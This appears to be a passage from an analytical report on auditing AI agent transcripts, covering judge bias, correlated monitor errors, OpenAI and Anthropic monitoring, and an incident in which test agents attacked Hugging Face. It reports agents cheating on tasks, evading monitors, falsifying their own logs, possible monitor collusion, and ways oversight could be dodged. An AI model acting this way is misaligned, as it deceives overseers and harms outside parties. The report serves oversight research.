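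Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by s − f, a weak judge magnifies any error in the other figures. A judge with an s − f of 0.3 needs roughly nine times as many labels as one with 0.9 to reach the same precision. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared correction for both models ranked the less accurate one first with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's quality differed enough between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. PPI++ did better because it used separate labels for each model.

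*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which looks for models whose answers contradict their own reasoning, uses one judge for all the models it compares, to control for differences between judges. Fiedler's result means that this judge may still be more reliable on some models than on others. A company that measured its reviewer's sensitivity on last year's agent should therefore measure it again on this year's.

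### Two reviewers that miss the same failures

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same failures as the first. If each misses 10% of failures and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. But the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment often failed together, and AI reviewers may do the same.

If each reviewer has a miss rate of m, the chance that both miss a failure is

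m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same failures. With m = 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss a failure | Extra failures the second reviewer finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4 or 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and people read everything that either one flags, they will read up to about 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

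Correlation between reviewers' misses can also lead auditors to underestimate how many failures remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Auditors can estimate the number of failures the same way, using two reviewers. If each finds 90 failures and 81 are the same, the estimated total is 90 × 90 / 81, or 100, which is correct if the misses are independent. If the true total is still 100 but the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers will share about 85 or 86 finds, and the same calculation gives a total of about 95. The reviewers will have found 94 or 95 between them, so the auditors will think almost nothing is left when five or six failures remain.

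### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice exams. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

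Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too, but the differences between pairs of models are still informative. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared features. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A company that buys its second reviewer from another supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

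Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of harmful transcripts. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. When two reviewers have the same miss rate, this κ equals the ρ in the formula for joint misses, so an auditor with enough known failures can measure ρ directly. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

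Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They worry that people will rely more on AI reviewers as models' mistakes get harder to find, while those reviewers come to share blind spots.

Both studies used exam questions and models that are now well out of date. Neither measured how often two reviewers overlook the same harmful transcript. Their results are a good reason to doubt that two reviewers are independent, but an audit can't take its value of ρ from them.

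### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research had found that language models rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves this problem. They had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

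Part of this correlation exists because better models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

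The effect probably arises because related models share false beliefs, and a judge that holds a false belief will accept an answer based on it. The judge need not recognise related models or want to help them. An AI reviewer in an audit is therefore likely to overlook mistakes it would have made itself. Deliberate harm may be different, because an agent that hides a data transfer isn't mistaken about what it is doing. The reviewer may still accept the agent's written justification, especially if the same argument would have convinced it in the agent's place.

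*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to measure this bias on their own data, because its size varies between datasets. A company could have two judges from different developers review transcripts from both developers' agents, with the same failures planted in each set. If each judge missed more failures in transcripts from its own developer's agent, the company would know to have each judge review the other developer's agent instead.

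### Weaker judges of stronger models

Reviewing every transcript is expensive, which tempts companies to use a smaller model as the reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for a single kind of statement, using GPT-4.1. At that price, checking a million similar transcripts would cost about £330,000 per question. Newer models may be cheaper, but a company would still save a lot by using a reviewer weaker than the agent it checks.

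Kim and colleagues used each AI judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges scored stronger models too low. A judge that is right on 70% of questions would give a perfect model a score of 70%, because it would mark the model's correct answers wrong on the other 30%. Models weaker than the judge tended to score too high, because the judge marked their shared mistakes as correct. This inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own company or model family.

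In an audit, a weak reviewer might therefore raise false alarms about clever but harmless work and accept a harmful step whose purpose it doesn't understand. But checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a reviewer that couldn't write the agent's code might still notice that the agent sent a customer file to an unfamiliar server. A judge grading an exam without an answer key has no such advantage, so these results may understate how well reviewers catch obvious harms. They are probably more relevant to subtle flaws in a program.

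There is also evidence that a weaker model can usefully supervise a stronger one during training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. The gain was larger when the two models' mistakes differed more. But the larger models had no incentive to hide their mistakes, as an agent under audit might, so the result doesn't show that a weak reviewer would catch deliberately hidden mistakes.

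### Checking scanners against human labels

UK AISI has used "scanners", programs that search transcripts for a particular pattern, mainly to find out whether its own tests worked properly. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a success rate shows how often an agent failed but not why. In one study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, the institute's researchers found that one model had refused to do the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The model had submitted apologies through the tool for submitting answers, and the test had counted these as failures to solve the problem.

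The researchers could confirm the refusals by searching for the words of the apology. For vaguer behaviour, such as giving up and asking the user for help, they used an AI scanner. It was more reliable when reading one message at a time than when reading a whole transcript, but a reviewer that works this way could miss harm that is apparent only across several messages. The researchers had validated the scanner only by spot-checking its positive and negative results, and said that a statistical check would have been better.

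Dubois and colleagues, many of whom work at the institute, have since described how to validate a scanner. After running it, researchers sample transcripts from every category of result, including those the scanner did not flag. People label the sample, preferably without seeing the scanner's answers, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* notes that one person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether the agent's code is valid, but that judging whether an output is harmful may take several. Researchers must validate the scanner again whenever they change the model it uses.

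Their worked example was a scanner for refusals. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of real refusals that the scanner caught with the share of its flags that were right. The check also showed that the definition of a refusal did not cover agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, so the researchers added this case to the scanner's instructions.

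Refusals are easy to recognise, and nobody was hiding them. The example shows that an AI scanner can match a human reader almost perfectly on a clear question, but the 0.998 does not measure the same model's ability to find concealed harm. Dubois and colleagues also list two questions they could not settle: how many labelled transcripts a validation needs, and how much a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

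### Faults that people had missed

Mohl and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI, gave scanners the harder task of finding four kinds of flaw in widely used tests of AI agents. They compared two scanner models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human graders. The scanners found several real flaws, including some that the graders said would have been difficult or impossible to find without help.

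In one test, an agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. Instead, it copied the labels from the code that drew the graph. In another test, an agent was supposed to repair a program. It searched the project's history, found the repair a human programmer had already made, and copied it, including the explanatory comment. The agent opened that repair at message 69 of a long transcript, where a tired reader could easily have missed it.

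The scanners also reduced how much people had to read. For the first kind of flaw, where an agent gets an answer it should not have, the two scanners together flagged about 27% of the transcripts. A person who read only those would have seen about 75% of the flaws, compared with about 27% from reading the same number at random. People were still needed because most of the flags were false alarms. One scanner model mistook an ordinary conversation with a customer for leaked information, and both flagged nearly every transcript from a hacking test where looking for hidden information was part of the task.

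Sensitivity varied widely, from 17% for Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools to 93% for GPT-5.4 on tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. Because Mohl and colleagues report results for each scanner and for both together, it is possible to compare the flaws that both missed with the number expected if their misses were independent:

| Kind of flaw | GPT-5.4 missed | Sonnet 4.6 missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
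|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get the answer | 30% | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Unclear answer format | 75% | 55% | 41% | 39% |
| Agent could pass by guessing | 7% | 56% | 4% | 7% |
| Broken tools | 26% | 83% | 22% | 22% |

The two scanners' misses look almost independent for two kinds of flaw and correlated for the other two. For the first kind, ρ is about 0.3. These estimates are rough because the graders confirmed only 10 to 62 examples of each flaw, but they suggest that a second model from another developer can find failures the first one missed, even if fewer than independence would predict. Running the same model twice probably adds less, since repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed more closely than the two models did.

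The human labels were also imperfect. In the final comparison, the graders could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have missed some flaws. A flaw that both the scanner and the graders miss counts as a correct result for the scanner. If a scanner finds 70 of 100 flaws, and the graders recognise those 70 but only 15 of the other 30, its measured sensitivity is 70 out of 85, or 82%, instead of 70%.

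The false-alarm rates were also far above the 0.1% in the company's example. The lowest for any single scanner was about 3%, which would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a million transcripts, and that scanner caught only a quarter of the flaws it was meant to detect. Mohl and colleagues did not try to optimize their scanners, and judging whether a test's instructions are unclear is more subjective than judging whether an agent stole a file. So a company might do much better with a scanner built for one specific harm, but it would have to measure both error rates on its own transcripts to find out.

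## AI monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI monitors to read the transcripts of their own agents, and people then review some of the flags. Many of these agents work on AI itself, including doing safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that the companies worry a model with unintended aims could use this access to sabotage that work. As far as GovAI knows, no other AI company has published information about this kind of monitoring.

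Most of the monitoring happens after the agent has acted ("offline"). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) combines the practices of several companies into an outline with three stages. First, an AI monitor reads the transcript, including the agent's written reasoning, and flags possible problems. A second stage filters and summarises the flags, and a small team then reads a few tens of cases a week.

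### OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, and it saw everything the agent had seen, written and done. People received the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

OpenAI reported that agents had tried to get commands past the monitors, worked around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some had also tried "prompt injection" on their users, slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the recipient would carry them out. In one case, something had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused. One reader of the announcement thought it was angry and wanted the messages to stop. The monitor caught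 the behaviour, but the transcript did not show why it happened.

OpenAI found no sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) or deliberate underperformance. It concluded that its agents were sometimes too eager to get around obstacles to a user's task, but it saw no sign that they had motives beyond the task. Since the monitor read almost everything, the value of this result depends on whether the monitor would have recognised sabotage.

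In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding transcripts, or 10 to 100 in a million, went to people for review. We can't tell from this low rate alone whether the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor misses a lot of misbehavior.

The 99.9% also applies only to coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI claims to monitor "most" settings across all its uses of frontier models. OpenAI said in March that the missing 0.1% of coding traffic came mainly from unusual set-ups and that it was working to cover them. Out of a million transcripts, 0.1% is 1,000. The gap would hardly matter if failures were scattered at random, but an agent that could choose where to misbehave might do so only where it isn't monitored.

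### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic's offline monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that the monitors check between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. After automated filtering and AI summaries, staff read about 50 transcripts a week, at most one in every million checked. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

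Some filtering is unavoidable, because if one person can read 50 transcripts a day, reading every flag would take about 400 full-time staff. But a filter that reduces 100,000 flags a week to 50 has to be very selective. Suppose 20 of the week's flags are serious. To pass 16 of them to the staff, the filter can let through only 34 of the other 99,980, or about one in 2,900. That false-alarm rate is about a hundredth of the lowest in Mohl and colleagues' study, though their scanners had a different task.

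Another limit is how many transcripts staff can read. If 500 flags in one week were serious, 50 readings could cover at most a tenth of them. The summaries may help, since one summary could alert staff to a problem that runs through many transcripts, but a summary can also omit the detail that made a transcript suspicious. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

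By these figures, the share of transcripts that reaches a person is 10 to 200 times higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The comparison is unreliable because the companies may count transcripts differently. For example, one might count a long session as a single transcript while the other counts each helper agent separately.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists offline monitoring alongside measures that can prevent an action, such as isolating agents from other systems, automatically blocking suspicious actions and reviewing code changes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the report also disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, which are programs that detect a particular kind of content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not internal agents,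 but a company that overlooked one gap for so long could be wrong about its coverage elsewhere.

### Detection as a product

A harmful act leads to a human response only if it gets through every stage of the system. The chance of this is

P = c × m × f × h,

where c is the share of harmful activity that the monitors cover, m is the chance that a monitor flags a harmful transcript it reads, f is the chance that the flag survives the later filters, and h is the chance that a person who sees the case recognises the problem.

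As an illustration with invented numbers, take the company with a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful:

| Stage | Chance of passing it (invented) | Harmful transcripts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the transcript | 95% | 95 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 86 |
| The flag survives the filters | 60% | 51 |
| A person recognises the problem | 80% | 41 |

The company detects 41% of its harmful transcripts, but an outsider who knew only the first two figures would estimate 86%. The company could also waste effort on the wrong stage. Complete coverage would raise detection to only 43%, while a filter that kept 90% of real failures would raise it to 62%.

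If an agent needs five harmful transcripts to reach its goal, rather than one, the chance of catching at least one rises from 41% to 93%, provided that each has an independent chance of detection. If all five exploit the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 41%.

The formula is exact only if each factor describes the transcripts that passed the previous stage. If the company tests its filter on every kind of harmful transcript, including subtle ones that the monitor would never have flagged, the filter will probably look worse than it is in practice, because the harmful transcripts it normally receives are more obvious. Reported coverage can make monitoring look better than it is. Companies report the share of all activity they monitor, but c is the share of harmful activity they monitor, which will be lower if harm is more common where nobody is monitoring.

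### Testing monitors with planted failures

Both companies test their monitors with planted failures, which they call synthetic attacks. If a monitor catches all 60 planted failures, its miss rate is at most 4.9% at 95% confidence (the zero-failure bound), so the company can claim a sensitivity of at least about 95%. If the monitor misses one of the 60, the company can claim only about 92%. To claim 99%, the company would have to plant 299 failures and have the monitor catch them all.

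The claim covers only failures like the planted ones. Suppose the 60 planted failures consist of ten examples each of six kinds of harm, such as data theft and tampering with a safety test. Catching all ten examples of one kind shows only that the monitor's sensitivity to that kind is at least 74%. The test doesn't measure sensitivity to a seventh kind at all. If the monitor caught only 10% of those failures, an agent that stuck to them would face a 10% chance of being flagged, regardless of how well the monitor did on the other six.

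A company can use planted failures to test one stage or the whole system. To test the whole system, it has to put them into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, then count how many a person eventually reports. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for example, face sanctions if they don't process test samples, whose known results are withheld from them, alongside those of real patients.

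Such a test would take reviewers more than a week if they read about 50 transcripts a week and received all 60 planted failures at once. The company could instead plant five a week for twelve weeks, which would use about a tenth of their reading. But if real failures are rare, even five a week would make harmful transcripts more common than usual, so the measured sensitivity would be too high because of the low-prevalence effect. Pistillo and colleagues also expect measured sensitivity to be too high, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

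Apollo has run some of these tests itself, inserting failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts and measuring what Anthropic's "auto mode" and OpenAI's "Codex auto-review" missed. The tests covered only the AI monitors, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

### What the companies have published

GovAI argues that outsiders can't tell from the published information how well either company's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts (m in the formula), but not how many of those flags reach a person (f). In the invented example, 35 of the 86 flagged failures never reach a person.

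OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported, along with others they had not. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, and employees notice and report the 20 most obvious cases. A monitor that flags those 20 and eight of the other 80 catches everything the employees reported but only 28% of the misbehaviour.

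GovAI and Pistillo and colleagues together give this picture of the published evidence:

| Factor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic | Nearly complete, but only for the most-used internal platform |
| Chance of a flag (m) | Comparison with employees' reports | Share of planted failures flagged |
| Chance of surviving the filters (f) | No figure | No figure; summaries not extensively tested |
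| Chance that a person recognises the problem (h) | No figure; reliability standards for reviewers are future work | No figure; human review not extensively tested |

GovAI makes five recommendations to the companies:

1. Report what fraction of the models' output the monitors read, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of planted failures the system sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.
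4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the planted failures resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

An outsider could calculate P from the first three figures without knowing m and f separately, because the fraction of planted failures that reach a person already combines them. For example, if coverage is 95%, 54% of planted failures reach a person, and 80% of those are escalated, P is again 41%. The resemblance between planted and real failures is the hardest of the five to check, because nobody has a collection of real sabotage attempts to compare with.

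Pistillo and colleagues propose combining these separate fractions into a single miss rate. A company would plant failures across all its agents' activity, including the parts its monitors do not cover, and report the share that neither monitors nor people caught. They suggest that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, develop this into a reporting standard. A single figure would be harder to misread, but the company would still need the separate fractions to know which stage to repair.

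### A monitor that is the same model as the agent

OpenAI decided to use its latest model as the monitor. A reader of its announcement objected that if the model ever started scheming, it might decide not to report a copy of itself. This would be collusion, which is worse than the correlated errors two models make by accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also lists collusion between monitor and agent as a risk that the companies recognise.

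The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to look for collusion and measure it. The researcher still thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models. The main fault OpenAI saw in its agents was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also had several monitors, including older models, read each transcript.

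There is a good case for this combination, because a strong model is more likely to understand what a strong agent is doing, while an older one may be less likely to collude with the agent. Nobody knows the real chance of collusion, but as an invented example, suppose the latest model catches 95% of failures when it is honest and has a 10% chance of colluding and reporting nothing. Its chance of catching a failure is then 85.5%. Adding an older model that catches only 60%, but never colludes and makes independent mistakes, would raise that to about 94%. Most of the gain comes from the case where the latest model colludes.

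Planted failures may also not reveal a monitor that covers for an agent. If the monitor could distinguish planted transcripts from real ones, it might flag every planted failure and still hide the agent's real ones. Some second models are also less independent than others. Another reader of the announcement noted that developers train small versions of a model on the larger one's output, so a small version may inherit the larger one's faults.

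Another reader asked how OpenAI had tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to work out such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the plan in the agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI's models did not yet seem able to control. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority.

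This defence depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend to do. If developers reward or penalise the reasoning during training, a model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. OpenAI has since disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. In its analyses, OpenAI found no clear decline in how well monitors could read the models' intentions, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims not to grade reasoning and is working on ways to prevent further accidents.

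### From a flag to a response

Offline monitoring also has to be fast enough to be useful. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. The monitor accounted for less than a tenth of the total delay. At Anthropic, staff almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

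A delay of hours or days may be acceptable if the agent is slowly spoiling a research project, since the company can discard the work, but it is too long if the agent has deleted a database or sent data outside the company.

Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in flags. They calculate that clearing 5,000 flags from one incident would take years (about two) if staff could review only 50 a week. This probably overstates the problem, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times as many flags every week and software handles nearly all of them. The company could also bring in more reviewers. But in an emergency it would have to either trust an untested filter or find those reviewers quickly.

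The remedy is to check some actions before they take effect. Some monitors do this, but they generally block only individual actions, so the agent can then try something else. Pistillo and colleagues think more aggressive blocking would slow the agents down, which helps explain why companies leave so much to offline review.

Anthropic extended real-time checks after Claude models gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. It had relied mainly on isolating the models, and decided it should not have depended on one layer of defence. On 31 August 2026 it announced classifiers that look for a model trying to leave its test environment or reaching the internet unexpectedly. The classifiers block the action, end the test and alert a person, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be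 Misleading*, Anthropic said in November that it had paused many tests that gave models internet access, and had added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed that access.

These changes apply to tests, where ending a run does little harm, but ending an agent's ordinary work after a false alarm is more disruptive. If real-time monitors raised false alarms on 0.1% of 50 million weekly transcripts, they would interrupt 50,000 harmless runs a week.

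### METR's review of Anthropic's report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Monitoring is only part of the argument for that rating. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown. The weaker claim about pervasive misalignment is reasonable, since a model misaligned in that way might also be serving as a monitor.

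METR reviewed this part of the report in October. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access Anthropic has since promised METR's embedded researchers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

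The review therefore gives more support to Anthropic's overall argument than to the monitors. A reviewer who has only a company's report can find weak reasoning in it, but can't plant failures or read the flags that the filter discarded, so P still has to be measured.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a company check which flags reach reviewers, how quickly, and whether the company handled past flags in time to prevent harm. It considers internal monitoring a practical subject for such work, based on a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

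Like other audit findings, these go out of date when the company changes its models. If it replaced either the monitor or the agent every month, it would need 720 planted failures a year to keep claiming a sensitivity of 95%.

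## When the log is false: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Every method of reviewing transcripts depends on the transcripts recording what the agent did. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents put false entries into their own transcripts during a test that ended in an attack on another company.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it in separate "sandboxes", or isolated computer environments. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.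 About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but wrongly thought that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

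In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents who used the board were split between solved and unsolved tasks in the same proportion as the tasks discussed there, a transcript from an unsolved task was about four times as likely to involve the board as one drawn at random. Auditors could therefore have sensibly started with a risk-based sample of transcripts from unsolved tasks.

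### Alerts before the attack

Staff at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the store crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day.

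The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate security alert from 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

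In June, the tool flagged the activity and people looked at it, but they judged it tolerable. A more sensitive monitor would not have corrected that judgment. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The alerts in June and July came from tools that monitor computers and networks, not from a review of transcripts. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on internal coding work, where it reported 99.9% coverage in March, rather than on research tests like this one. It has since extended the monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI also improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than a test on failures nobody had seen before would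 be.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

At the end of July OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days over three visits. By the last visit they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

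For the first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for known signs of the break-in. To check whether the set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript in the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so even a perfect reading of every transcript would have missed most of it.

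OpenAI then supplied a broader set, using a simple rule to select ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The investigators repeated their check with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message and six more to a likely author, but could not place the last one. METR believes the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This is reasonable, although one unplaced message in 100 is compatible with other agents having produced up to about 4.7%. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity.

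The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It could not reveal agents that never used the board, and METR found that some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

### The AI system that did the reading

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators ran 12 searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or tampering with a log. The model listed the most relevant entries and scored each from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI agents then read the highest-scoring entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The work produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for three people to check by hand in the time they had.

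METR describes several errors that it took some time to catch. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

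GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators faced the problem of a monitor that is the same model as some of the agents it reads. They noticed no case of it lying in its analysis, but aren't confident that they would have. They could have given some of the transcripts to another developer's model, or planted known falsifications to measure how many GPT-5.6 Sol missed. METR reports no such measurement, so its counts of hidden behaviour are best read as minimums:

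| What METR estimated | Result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 of 1,200 | Depends on an AI model's labels |
| Agents clearly interested in altering their records | At least 20% | About 50% in earlier estimates with looser criteria |
| Transcripts with falsified entries | At least 96 of about 1,300 | The search missed some known cases |
| Agents that considered alerting a person | 3 to 6, none of which did so | The search may have missed others |

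### Scope and redactions

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered how the agents behaved, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had responded, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Concern about a wider pattern also led Anthropic to search its own transcripts.

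OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some technical figures. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits worrying that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

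METR has called for broader independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies address those causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### What the 7% means

METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In these transcripts, the log shows a command or result that differs from what happened. For example, an agent ran a test command that should have printed one word, but the log shows a different word. The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of entries that were false. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the work, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) describes all the cases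 they saw as easy-to-notice tests.

The 7% is a share of a group made up almost entirely of agents that used the message board, so it is not an estimate for OpenAI's agents in general. The exact number of agents in the ExploitGym runs is not public. If there were 30,000 and no others falsified anything, the rate across the runs would be about 0.3%.

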